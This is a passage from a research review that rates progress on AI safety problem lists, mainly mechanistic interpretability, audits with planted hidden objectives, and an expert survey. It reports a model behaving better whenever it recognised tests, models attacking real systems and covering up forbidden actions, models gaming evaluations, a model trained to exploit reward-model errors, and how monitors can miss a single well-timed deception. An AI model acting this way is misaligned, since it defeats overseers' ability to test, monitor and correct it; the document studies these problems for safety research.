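The perfect score for development and deployment is less impressive than it looks, because those challenges mostly concern existing techniques and there was nearly always a method to rate. The sociotechnical challenges score lower partly because their remedies are hard to measure. Governance, for example, is rated "proposed" even though some rules are already in force, because a count of safety frameworks doesn't show that anyone is safer. As on the 2021 list, no problem has an agreed test for everything it describes, so none is rated "working".

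Four of the ratings are borderline. A stricter rater might lower reasoning and poisoning to "proposed", which would leave 11 of 18 (61%) at "partial" or higher. A more generous rater might raise in-context learning and governance, which would bring the count to 15 of 18 (83%). If the choice of values doesn't belong on the scale, the share is 13 of 17 (76%).

### Splitting the evaluation challenge

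The evaluation challenge has seven sub-challenges, which can be rated separately.

| Sub-challenge | Research questions | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that depend on the prompt | 2 | Automated search for good prompts | Partial |
| Test questions in the training data | 3 | New or secret questions | Partial |
| Failures hidden by training | 1 | Further training on demonstrations | Partial |
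| Biased AI judges | 2 | Changes to the judging procedure | Partial |
| Unreliable human judges | 2 | Help from AI | Partial |
| Blind spots in the research community | 1 | Tests in more languages | Partial |
| Scalable oversight | 2 | Debate | Proposed |

Contamination has the best remedy. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, before any model can have trained on them. The paper found strong signs of contamination in results on an older competition from 2024. But later models can train on the published problems, so testers have to keep finding new ones. The ratings for AI judges and human judges are weaker because they rest on studies from before 2025 that Anwar and colleagues cite.

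The evaluation challenge as a whole is rated "partial". When its seven parts are rated separately, six (86%) are "partial", and these contain 11 of the challenge's 13 research questions (85%). The single rating hides the exception, scalable oversight, which concerns models that are more capable than the people testing them.

Splitting the evaluation challenge into its seven parts also changes the result for the whole list. The list then has 24 problems, of which 18 (75%) are rated "partial" or higher. The share rises from 72%, even though the split exposed a weakness, because six "partial" ratings replace one. If we instead rated the evaluation challenge, and no other, by its weakest part, the share would fall to 12 of 18 (67%).

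## Rating the 2025 list on mechanistic interpretability

The single rating of "partial" for interpretability tools on the 2024 list does not show which parts of the work are going well. Sharkey and colleagues divide the subject much more finely. Their paper's headings give 15 problems when each of the three steps of reverse engineering is counted separately. Policy and governance appears in two parts of the paper but counts only once, among the socio-technical problems.

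### Taking a network apart

A neural network passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Reverse engineering a network starts with splitting it into parts that a person could study one at a time. The obvious parts are the neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers, but a neuron can respond to things that seem unrelated. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore look for better units.

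The second step is to describe what each part does, meaning what activates it and what it then changes in the rest of the network. Researchers often start with the inputs that activate a part most strongly, which can mislead them. If the 20 strongest examples are all about Paris, researchers who read only those may label the part "Paris" and miss that it also responds, more weakly, to a hundred other subjects.

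A description is a hypothesis, so the third step is to test it. A researcher can check whether the description predicts when the part will be active on new text, or change the part and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have often treated their hypotheses as conclusions.

The opposite approach starts with a concept that a researcher picks, such as deception. The researcher collects examples with and without it, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart from the network's activations alone. Probes take little compute, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use in its decisions.

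### Sparse dictionary learning

Sparse dictionary learning, which belongs to the first step, usually takes the form of a sparse autoencoder. It assumes that each list of activations is a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Training tries to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, where *x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations. Each *d*ᵢ is a dictionary item, a direction of length 1, and *f*ᵢ is a number, zero or higher, for how strongly that item is present. The reconstruction, *x̂*, is the sum of the items, each multiplied by its strength. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. A small network computes the strengths from *x*, and training adjusts this network and the dictionary together.

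Suppose that *x* = (3, 4.1), that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and that λ is 0.5.

| Strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4.1, 0 | (3, 4.1) | 0 | 3.550 | 3.550 |
| 0, 0.1, 5 | (3, 4.1) | 0 | 2.550 | 2.550 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0.010 | 2.500 | 2.510 |
| 0, 0, 4.83 | (2.90, 3.86) | 0.066 | 2.415 | 2.481 |

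The last row is the best possible answer. It explains the activations with a single item, which makes the result readable. But it omits the small remainder that the second row captured, and it gives the third item a strength below 5.08, the value that would fit best. Real dictionaries do this to lists of thousands of numbers, with up to millions of items.

The discarded detail affects the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues list the size of the reconstruction error as one of the method's faults. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

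Sparsity is also only a stand-in for readability, and training can improve the first at the expense of the second. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two directions at right angles, and a text about an elephant contains each with a strength of 1. Using a separate item for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single item that points halfway between them can represent the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined item, and the item that people have labelled "animal" does not activate on elephants. Someone who relied on that label to detect animals would miss elephants, and a similar gap in detecting deception could be dangerous.

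The method also assumes that networks represent concepts as directions that add together, although many of a network's operations are nonlinear. It doesn't explain how the items in a dictionary are arranged relative to each other. For example, a model may represent the days of the week as points around a circle, while a dictionary just lists seven items. Covering every layer of a large model also takes a lot of computation. The deepest fault is probably that a dictionary splits up activations, which are the results of a computation, rather than the mechanisms that produce them. A researcher can know exactly which items are active in two neighbouring layers without knowing how the network computed one set from the other.

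### Dictionaries against simpler tools

If dictionaries find a model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, using probes trained to detect a property of a text. They deliberately included hard conditions where clean concepts should have helped, such as few examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on dictionary items sometimes beat ordinary methods on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

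Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had expected probes built on these dictionaries to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. The dictionaries also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by collecting examples of it.

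Their main illustration is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action whenever it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took one pair of contrasting prompts, calculated the difference between the activations they produced, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, which raised the rate to about 8%. This technique, called steering, needs no dictionary, and dictionaries did not beat it here despite years of work on them.

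The 8% is only a rough guide to how the model would behave in real use. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. But interfering with activations can itself cause odd behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues call telling the two effects apart a core difficulty. Even so, the audit would have been badly misleading without steering.

### Circuits and parameters

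Researchers use circuit tracing to try to get from a model's parts to its mechanisms. Anthropic described the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Both papers appeared in the company's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

The researchers first train a more readable replacement for part of the model. Like a dictionary, the replacement uses sparse items, but it has to imitate what the original layers compute, not only reproduce their activations. They then run one prompt through it and add terms to correct its errors. Next, they calculate how much each active item contributed to the others and to the reply, and discard the weak links. The remaining links form a graph of how the model got from the prompt to its reply. Finally, they suppress or strengthen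 items in the original model to see whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

One of these graphs showed Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model had already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it wrote that line's first word. This was a real discovery about a commercial model, but the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers a single prompt. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model attends to them.

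Parameter decomposition answers the complaint that dictionaries don't split up mechanisms, by splitting up the network's parameters instead. If θ stands for all of them, the aim is to write

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

where each *P* is a full-sized set of parameters that carries out one mechanism. The components have to add up to the original network, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. For instance, one component might matter only when the network is adding numbers, and removing it should then leave everything else alone. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), and Sharkey is one of them. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, though at a high cost in computing power. By itself, this work would earn a "proposed". It also shows that specialists had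 a definite response to a fault on their own list in the same month that they published it.

### Audits with planted faults

It is hard to check a description of a model when nobody knows the right answer, so some researchers now train models in which they already know it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward models used in RLHF, including by exploiting their errors. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three identified the aim. The fourth had access only to the model's replies, while the others also had its weights and training data.

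*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of that month's research, praises the blind design because it stops researchers from unconsciously choosing methods they already know will succeed. It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but interpretability wasn't the only reason, because they also searched the training data and questioned the model. A company that audits its own model can do the same, but an outside auditor may get neither the data nor the weights.

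Even with more teams, an audit of this kind would be limited because people planted the aim and knew roughly what sort of thing the teams should look for. A model that developed a bad aim during ordinary training might represent it less neatly, and a team that found nothing wouldn't know whether to keep looking.

### Translating activations into text

The newest tools turn activations into sentences. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. The training examples can only include activations whose contents researchers can find out.

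Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. They make two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average of

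‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text allows a closer reconstruction, and the reconstructor learns from the same examples. This is the dictionary idea again, with a paragraph of English in place of a short list of items.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training.

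This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. The researchers guard against this by first training both on summaries that Claude wrote, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The explanations stay readable, but they often contain false details. When a document mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king who didn't appear in it. Explanations are usually right about the theme, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring words.

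The tool has already been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One apparent clue was a mention of vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original languages.

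They also tested whether the explanation is related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet, replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations could make it end the second line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were strange.

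Nobody can check the explanations of a model's hidden suspicions of being tested against the truth, so the researchers checked whether the measurements moved in the right direction. The explanations mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In a version of the planted-fault audit, AI agents with the explanations found the cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with other tools. The agents with the explanations could succeed without the training data, which the human teams in 2025 had relied on.

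Nearly all of these results come from the method's inventors, and independent tests could find weaker ones. But another researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a closely related method at about the same time, and Anthropic has released code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore check the method much more easily than most of what happens inside AI companies.

A related but less wordy method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to list the concepts that the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably when they discarded groups of activations that gave poor readings. They ask readers to treat this finding as they would a colleague's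 preliminary experiment.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at DeepMind had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The progress of ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them. The error in dictionaries showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part did. Models had also started to act as agents over long chains of reasoning, which most existing techniques couldn't handle.

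Nanda, who leads the team, had already been losing hope. In introducing an interview with him on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main goal had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and explaining how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well.

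But most of Lindsey's reasons are about the demand for interpretability. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

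Three signatories of DeepMind's announcement (Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai) also co-wrote the 2025 list, as did Lindsey. A journal had published the final version of the list, by Sharkey and colleagues, only that September. So some of the list's own authors moved away from its central problems within two years, and those at DeepMind did so within one.

Neither laboratory thinks full understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and say it should continue. Their claim is about where one more researcher would do the most good.

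Some researchers think the pessimism came too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the field's founding evidence. They usually explain neurons like the one for cats and cars by superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers would then have to untangle the network, for instance with a dictionary, before they could study it. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. With later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

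If Cammarata is right, the first step of reverse engineering is largely unnecessary, and much of the list's most technical section is about repairing a tool nobody needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the idea during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

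The published results are promising but inconclusive. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%. Even that increase may be significant, because early scaling laws implied that ten times as much computing power lowers a language model's loss by about 11%, so 2.9% corresponds to a bit less than a factor of two in computing power. This would still be much better than the factor of ten for GPT-4's dictionary, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures. Labelling 99% of the neurons in a network of a million would also leave 10,000 unexplained,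 and a person would still have to work out what the labelled ones do together.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the pragmatic approach itself. It argues that the approach makes interpretability methods compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, which aren't necessarily the ones that produce understanding. This seems right for tasks such as classifying text, but less convincing for audits with planted faults, where the task is to find out what the model is doing. The post also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence of a translation, and that the translator may invent the thoughts it reports. The second objection fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found about false details.

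### Solved, dropped or replaced

After a change of course like this, a problem can disappear from a laboratory's plans for very different reasons. A count of the problems people still work on would not distinguish between these reasons.

| What happened | Evidence that a rater needs | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers solved the problem | A method passes an agreed test | "Working", with no mark |
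| They dropped it as too hard | They say they have stopped and name nothing in its place | The earned status, marked "recast" |
| They replaced it with an easier problem | They name a new aim and explain how it serves the original purpose | The earned status, marked "recast", with a note of the new aim |

Nobody has solved any of the 15 problems, though researchers have settled smaller questions. For example, some doubted that sparse autoencoders would work at all on the largest models, but Nanda and colleagues say the field has shown that they do.

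Their decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders concerns a method. The problem of splitting a network into meaningful parts would remain even if everyone abandoned dictionaries, and Cammarata, who has abandoned them, is still working on it. A rater should therefore not mark a problem as "recast" just because researchers have lost interest in its most popular method.

The 2025 list earns its mark for the change of aim. Complete reverse engineering was supposed to let people find out whether a model is deceiving them. Both laboratories still want to know that, but they now hope to find out by catching particular cases. This new approach has already produced results that the original programme hadn't, including the repaired audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

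The replacement serves only part of the original purpose, though. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of deceptive episodes, independently of one another. A model that deceives people 20 times will almost certainly be caught at least once, since the chance that the monitor misses every episode is 0.1²⁰. But if the model deceives people only once, when it matters most, there is a 10% chance that the monitor will miss it. A full explanation of the model could in principle have revealed the tendency beforehand. Monitors can therefore replace such an explanation well for studying frequent misbehaviour, but much less well for ruling out a rare disaster.

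Three problems on the list get the mark: splitting networks into parts, describing the parts, and finding the circuits that connect them. They closely match the goal that Lindsey says is no longer the main one. Validation doesn't get the mark, because both laboratories still want to test their explanations and have become stricter about how they do so. The mark doesn't mean the whole field has moved on, as Goodfire's work shows.

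### The ratings and the tally

| Problem | Best approach now | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Methods and foundations* | | | |
| Splitting a network into parts | Sparse dictionaries | Nanda and colleagues: useful for discovery, but with persistent errors | Partial (recast) |
| Describing the parts | Automated descriptions of neurons | testingthewaters: Goodfire's descriptions help predict behaviour | Partial (recast) |
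| Validating descriptions | Audits with planted faults | Marks and colleagues: three of four teams succeeded | Partial |
| Looking for chosen concepts | Probes and steering | Nanda and colleagues: measured misalignment up from 0% to 8% | Partial |
| Finding circuits | Circuit tracing | Anthropic: insight on about a quarter of prompts | Partial (recast) |
| Automating the research | AI agents that investigate models | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: better than agents with other tools | Partial |
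| *Applications* | | | |
| Monitoring and auditing | Monitors that read activations | Lindsey: in use, but not a main defence | Partial |
| Control | Steering | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: changed a rhyme about half the time | Partial |
| Predicting behaviour | Forecasts from a model's internals | Nanda and colleagues: a recommended test of understanding | Proposed |
| Better training and inference | Tracing faults to training data | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: one fault found, no measured gain | Proposed |
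| Microscope AI | Extracting new concepts | Sharkey and colleagues: chess ideas for grandmasters | Proposed |
| More kinds of model | The same tools on other architectures | Cammarata: legible neurons in image and language models | Partial |
| Human-computer interaction | Showing users what a model infers about them | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: inferred traits are readable, but no trial with users | Proposed |
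| *Socio-technical problems* | | | |
| Policy and governance | Interpretability in audits before release | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: used by a company on its own model | Proposed |
| Social and philosophical questions | Judging methods by practical results | *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*: disputed | Proposed |

| Group | Proposed or higher | Partial or higher | Working | Recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
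| Methods and foundations | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 6 | 3 |
| Applications | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| Socio-technical problems | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| All | 15 of 15 (100%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 3 |

The methods rate higher than the applications partly because they are held to a lower standard. A tool that reveals something about a current model helps with describing models, but an application needs evidence that it benefits somebody. No problem has an agreed test of success. Tests with planted faults come closest, since the organisers know the right answer, but they cover only the kinds of fault that people think to plant.

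A rater could reasonably raise two of the "proposed" ratings. Finding the faulty data behind the Russian replies helped with a real model, and a rater might accept that without a measured gain. The chess work might already count as microscope AI, although chess ideas aren't new science. Raising both ratings would bring the share at "partial" or higher to 11 of 15 (73%).

Rating the three recast problems more strictly could lower the share much further. They are rated "partial" because existing methods explain some, but never all, of what happens inside current models. A stricter rater could insist that the list requires a complete account, which no method has come close to providing for a large model, and rate all three "proposed". Only 6 of 15 problems (40%) would then reach "partial". Deleting the three because leading laboratories no longer put them first would instead give 6 of 12 (50%).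 That is ten percentage points higher than under the strict rating, but the increase would not reflect any progress in explaining models.

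## Checking the ratings against expert judgement and research effort

One rater assigned statuses to all 45 problems on the three lists, so there is no second set of ratings to compare them with. Surveys of specialists and counts of research projects are the next best check, though neither measures status directly. A survey can show what researchers expect more funding to achieve, and a count of projects shows where people are working. Expectations and project counts can both be high for a problem on which nobody has made much progress.

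### The 2025 survey of research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security. They drew the areas largely from the 2024 list by Anwar and colleagues, revised them with the help of about 15 experts, and excluded governance. For each area, respondents marked their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

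The organisers invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 answered between December 2024 and early March 2025. They gave 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, which left 76.

| Mean tractability | Areas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 17 | 22% |
| 3 to below 4 | 50 | 66% |
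| Below 3 | 9 | 12% |

A mean of 4 corresponds to "agree" and 3 to "neutral", so for two thirds of the areas the respondents leaned only mildly towards thinking the money would help. 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues find more encouraging. But the average respondent rated about ten areas. If each area had only a 25% chance of getting two high scores, 94% of people who rated ten areas would still give at least one area two high scores.

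The mean scores for single areas are imprecise. Thirty-three of the 76 tractability scores, including ten of the top 17, are means of only three or four answers. With four answers, one person switching from "agree" to "disagree" lowers the mean by half a point. The answers also weren't a random sample, since people chose which areas to rate and many presumably chose the ones they work in. Even for a random sample with a typical spread of one point, the 95% confidence interval around a mean of four answers would extend about 1.6 points either way.

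Some results are firmer, such as the rating for detecting hidden capabilities, including sandbagging. Sixteen people rated it, and the published mean (4.25) and variance (0.20) are possible only if all 16 agreed or strongly agreed that the money would help.

O'Brien and colleagues also multiply importance by tractability to get a "promise" score. They describe their 15 most promising areas as having at least 4 on both scales, but two of them score below 4 on tractability. One of these, the study of how LLMs reason, scores 3.5 and also appears on their list of important areas where progress is hard, so the full table of results is a better guide than either shortlist.

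The 29 dropped areas include everything on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They also include four of the seven areas on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling, so the survey is no help with the borderline rating for in-context learning.

### Where scores and statuses disagree

Ten of the survey's areas have a reasonably close counterpart among the problems rated in the earlier sections and are useful for comparison.

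| Survey area | Tractability | Answers | Closest rated problem | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.25 | 16 | Evaluations | Partial |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.22 | 9 | Models acting as agents | Partial |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.00 | 4 | Choice of values | Proposed |
| Safety when many agents interact | 3.86 | 7 | Many agents together | Proposed |
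| Poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 4 | Poisoning and backdoors | Partial |
| Debate | 3.50 | 10 | Scalable oversight | Proposed |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 3.25 | 8 | Looking for chosen concepts | Partial |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.25 | 4 | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Partial |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.17 | 6 | Finding circuits | Partial (recast) |
| Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.00 | 4 | Adversarial robustness | Partial |

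The three areas with the status "proposed" have an average tractability of 3.8, and the seven with "partial" average 3.6. The difference is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign in these averages that experts expect more progress where better methods already exist.

The ratings and the experts disagree most clearly on jailbreaks. Existing defences measurably reduce them, yet the four respondents were barely more positive than neutral. AI companies already pay for this work because jailbreaks embarrass them, so another $10 million might add little. Attackers also adapt, which makes progress hard to sustain. The respondents may also have answered before Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025, since most invitations went out in December and the survey closed a few weeks after the test.

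Debate scored higher than jailbreaks, although nobody has shown that it works on tasks beyond human ability. The higher score is consistent with debate's lower status, because researchers can run many informative experiments on a young method for $10 million. If O'Brien and colleagues had asked how close each method was to working, the order might well have been different.

The survey results for agent oversight fit its status well. The published mean and variance imply that eight of the nine respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the money would help, and the ninth was neutral. Restricted access and live monitoring already do some good, and much of the remaining work is to build and test better versions.

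Eliciting latent knowledge means finding information that a model has but doesn't include in its answers. Respondents rated it important (4.25) but not very tractable, which is a good reason to read its status in the table narrowly. Probes can find a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. It is much harder to extract whatever information a model has when people can't check the answer, and this version of the problem deserves only "proposed". Tools that translate activations into text came after the survey and are meant to address this problem, but their output still includes made-up details.

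The published variance for circuit analysis implies that at least two of the six respondents agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress and at least two disagreed, a split the mean does not show. A 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.7, which covers most of the scale. Within two years, DeepMind and Anthropic had moved away from complete reverse engineering while Goodfire continued it, so the disagreement in the survey was a better guide to what followed than the average.

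#### Low scores for problems with methods

Several of the nine areas rated below 3 have well-known methods. Using feedback from AI systems to train other AI systems scored 2.8 among ten respondents, although companies already train models this way. Strict access controls for a model's weights scored 2.75. Security engineers know a lot about access control, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that work of this kind needs more money and several more years. A low score can therefore mean that a problem is expensive to work on, or that others are already funding the work.

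At least one low score looks wrong in hindsight. Limiting what models can learn to do during their main training averaged 2.8 among five respondents, with at least two on each side. Filtering training data has since proved to be one of the more durable safeguards against misuse of open-weight models. A separate area that included filtering scored 3.5, so the respondents weren't uniformly pessimistic about the idea.

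### Evidence since the survey closed

No later survey seems to repeat these questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a much larger group of 272 experts, but to rank risks, not research problems. Those rankings don't measure tractability, because a risk can be urgent whether or not anybody knows how to reduce it. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, surveyed alignment researchers and the wider community on controversial questions, such as how useful benchmarks remain as models get better at recognising tests. That survey doesn't give tractability scores either.

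AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that, in an earlier survey, alignment researchers generally didn't believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that its agendas covered the plausible approaches well. This lower confidence in the field as a whole doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a researcher can think that $10 million would produce good results on agent monitoring and still doubt that all such results together would be enough.

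The amount of research that $10 million buys has probably changed too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that did the research themselves, on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The human comparison group had 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the human group may not represent the best alignment researchers. The experiments also didn't test whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

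If this approach keeps working, the 2025 scores are probably too low for problems with a good automatic measure of progress. They may still be about right for problems like value clarification, where nobody can tell an automated researcher whether its last idea was an improvement.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In their 2022 follow-up to the first list, Hendrycks and Woodside scored 12 problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave a short reason for each score, which makes the scores easier to check than the survey's means. The table's last column gives the current status of the closest rated problem.

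| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averseness to power | 3 | 3 | 2 | No close match |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Proposed |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Partial |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Partial |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | Partial |
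| Trojan horse models (backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Partial |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | Partial |
| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Partial |
| ML for better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Proposed |

These scores predicted the statuses fairly well. Of the 11 problems with a counterpart, all eight with a tractability of 2 or 3 are now "partial", while two of the three with a tractability of 1 are still "proposed". If the two "proposed" ratings had been assigned at random among the 11, the chance of both landing in the group of three would have been 3 in 55, or about 5%. That is suggestive, but the rater knew the old scores and may have been influenced by them. Hendrycks and Woodside's scores may match the statuses better than the survey's do because they weren't based on a fixed sum over two years.

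The reasons behind the scores have a more mixed record. Cyberdefence got the only 3 because it was an application of machine learning that didn't necessarily need new fundamental research. Progress has indeed been fast, but the biggest advance has been in finding vulnerabilities, which also helps attackers. The authors had limited the area to clearly defensive tools, such as malware detectors, and explicitly excluded automated systems that probe for weaknesses.

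Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that transparency, which includes interpretability, had always struggled to find a solid line of attack and had failed to meet its own goals. One such goal was finding a special function that another person had planted in a model. In 2025, most of the teams in the blind audit led by Marks and Treutlein did find a planted aim, though not by interpretability alone. A problem with the lowest score had reached a milestone within three years. The more ambitious goal of understanding whole networks has gone about as badly as Hendrycks and Woodside expected.

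Cooperative AI got a 1 because meaningful research on decisions by several agents over time was especially difficult in 2022. Three years later, in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the six areas on interactions between agents scored between 3.8 and 4.25. By then, researchers had language models that could negotiate and use tools, which made experiments much easier to set up, but the status is still "proposed".

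The worst decision was to leave proxy gaming out of the 2022 table because it was "not clearly an area in its own right" and looked like a mixture of other problems. By 2025, leading models were gaming their tests often enough for evaluators to measure it routinely, and proxy gaming had become one of the most concrete problems in alignment.

### Missing science and missing adoption

For some problems, a lack of ideas isn't the main obstacle. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* came out of a two-day meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. Its summary by policy area distinguishes gaps in knowledge from failures to use existing knowledge.

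Child safety is its clearest case of the second kind. The contributors consider the science comparatively mature. Developers can remove abuse material from training data and can detect and label generated images. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can easily strip out of a model. Incidents of people using AI to make fake nude images of others have greatly increased, partly because some commercial providers lack effective safeguards.

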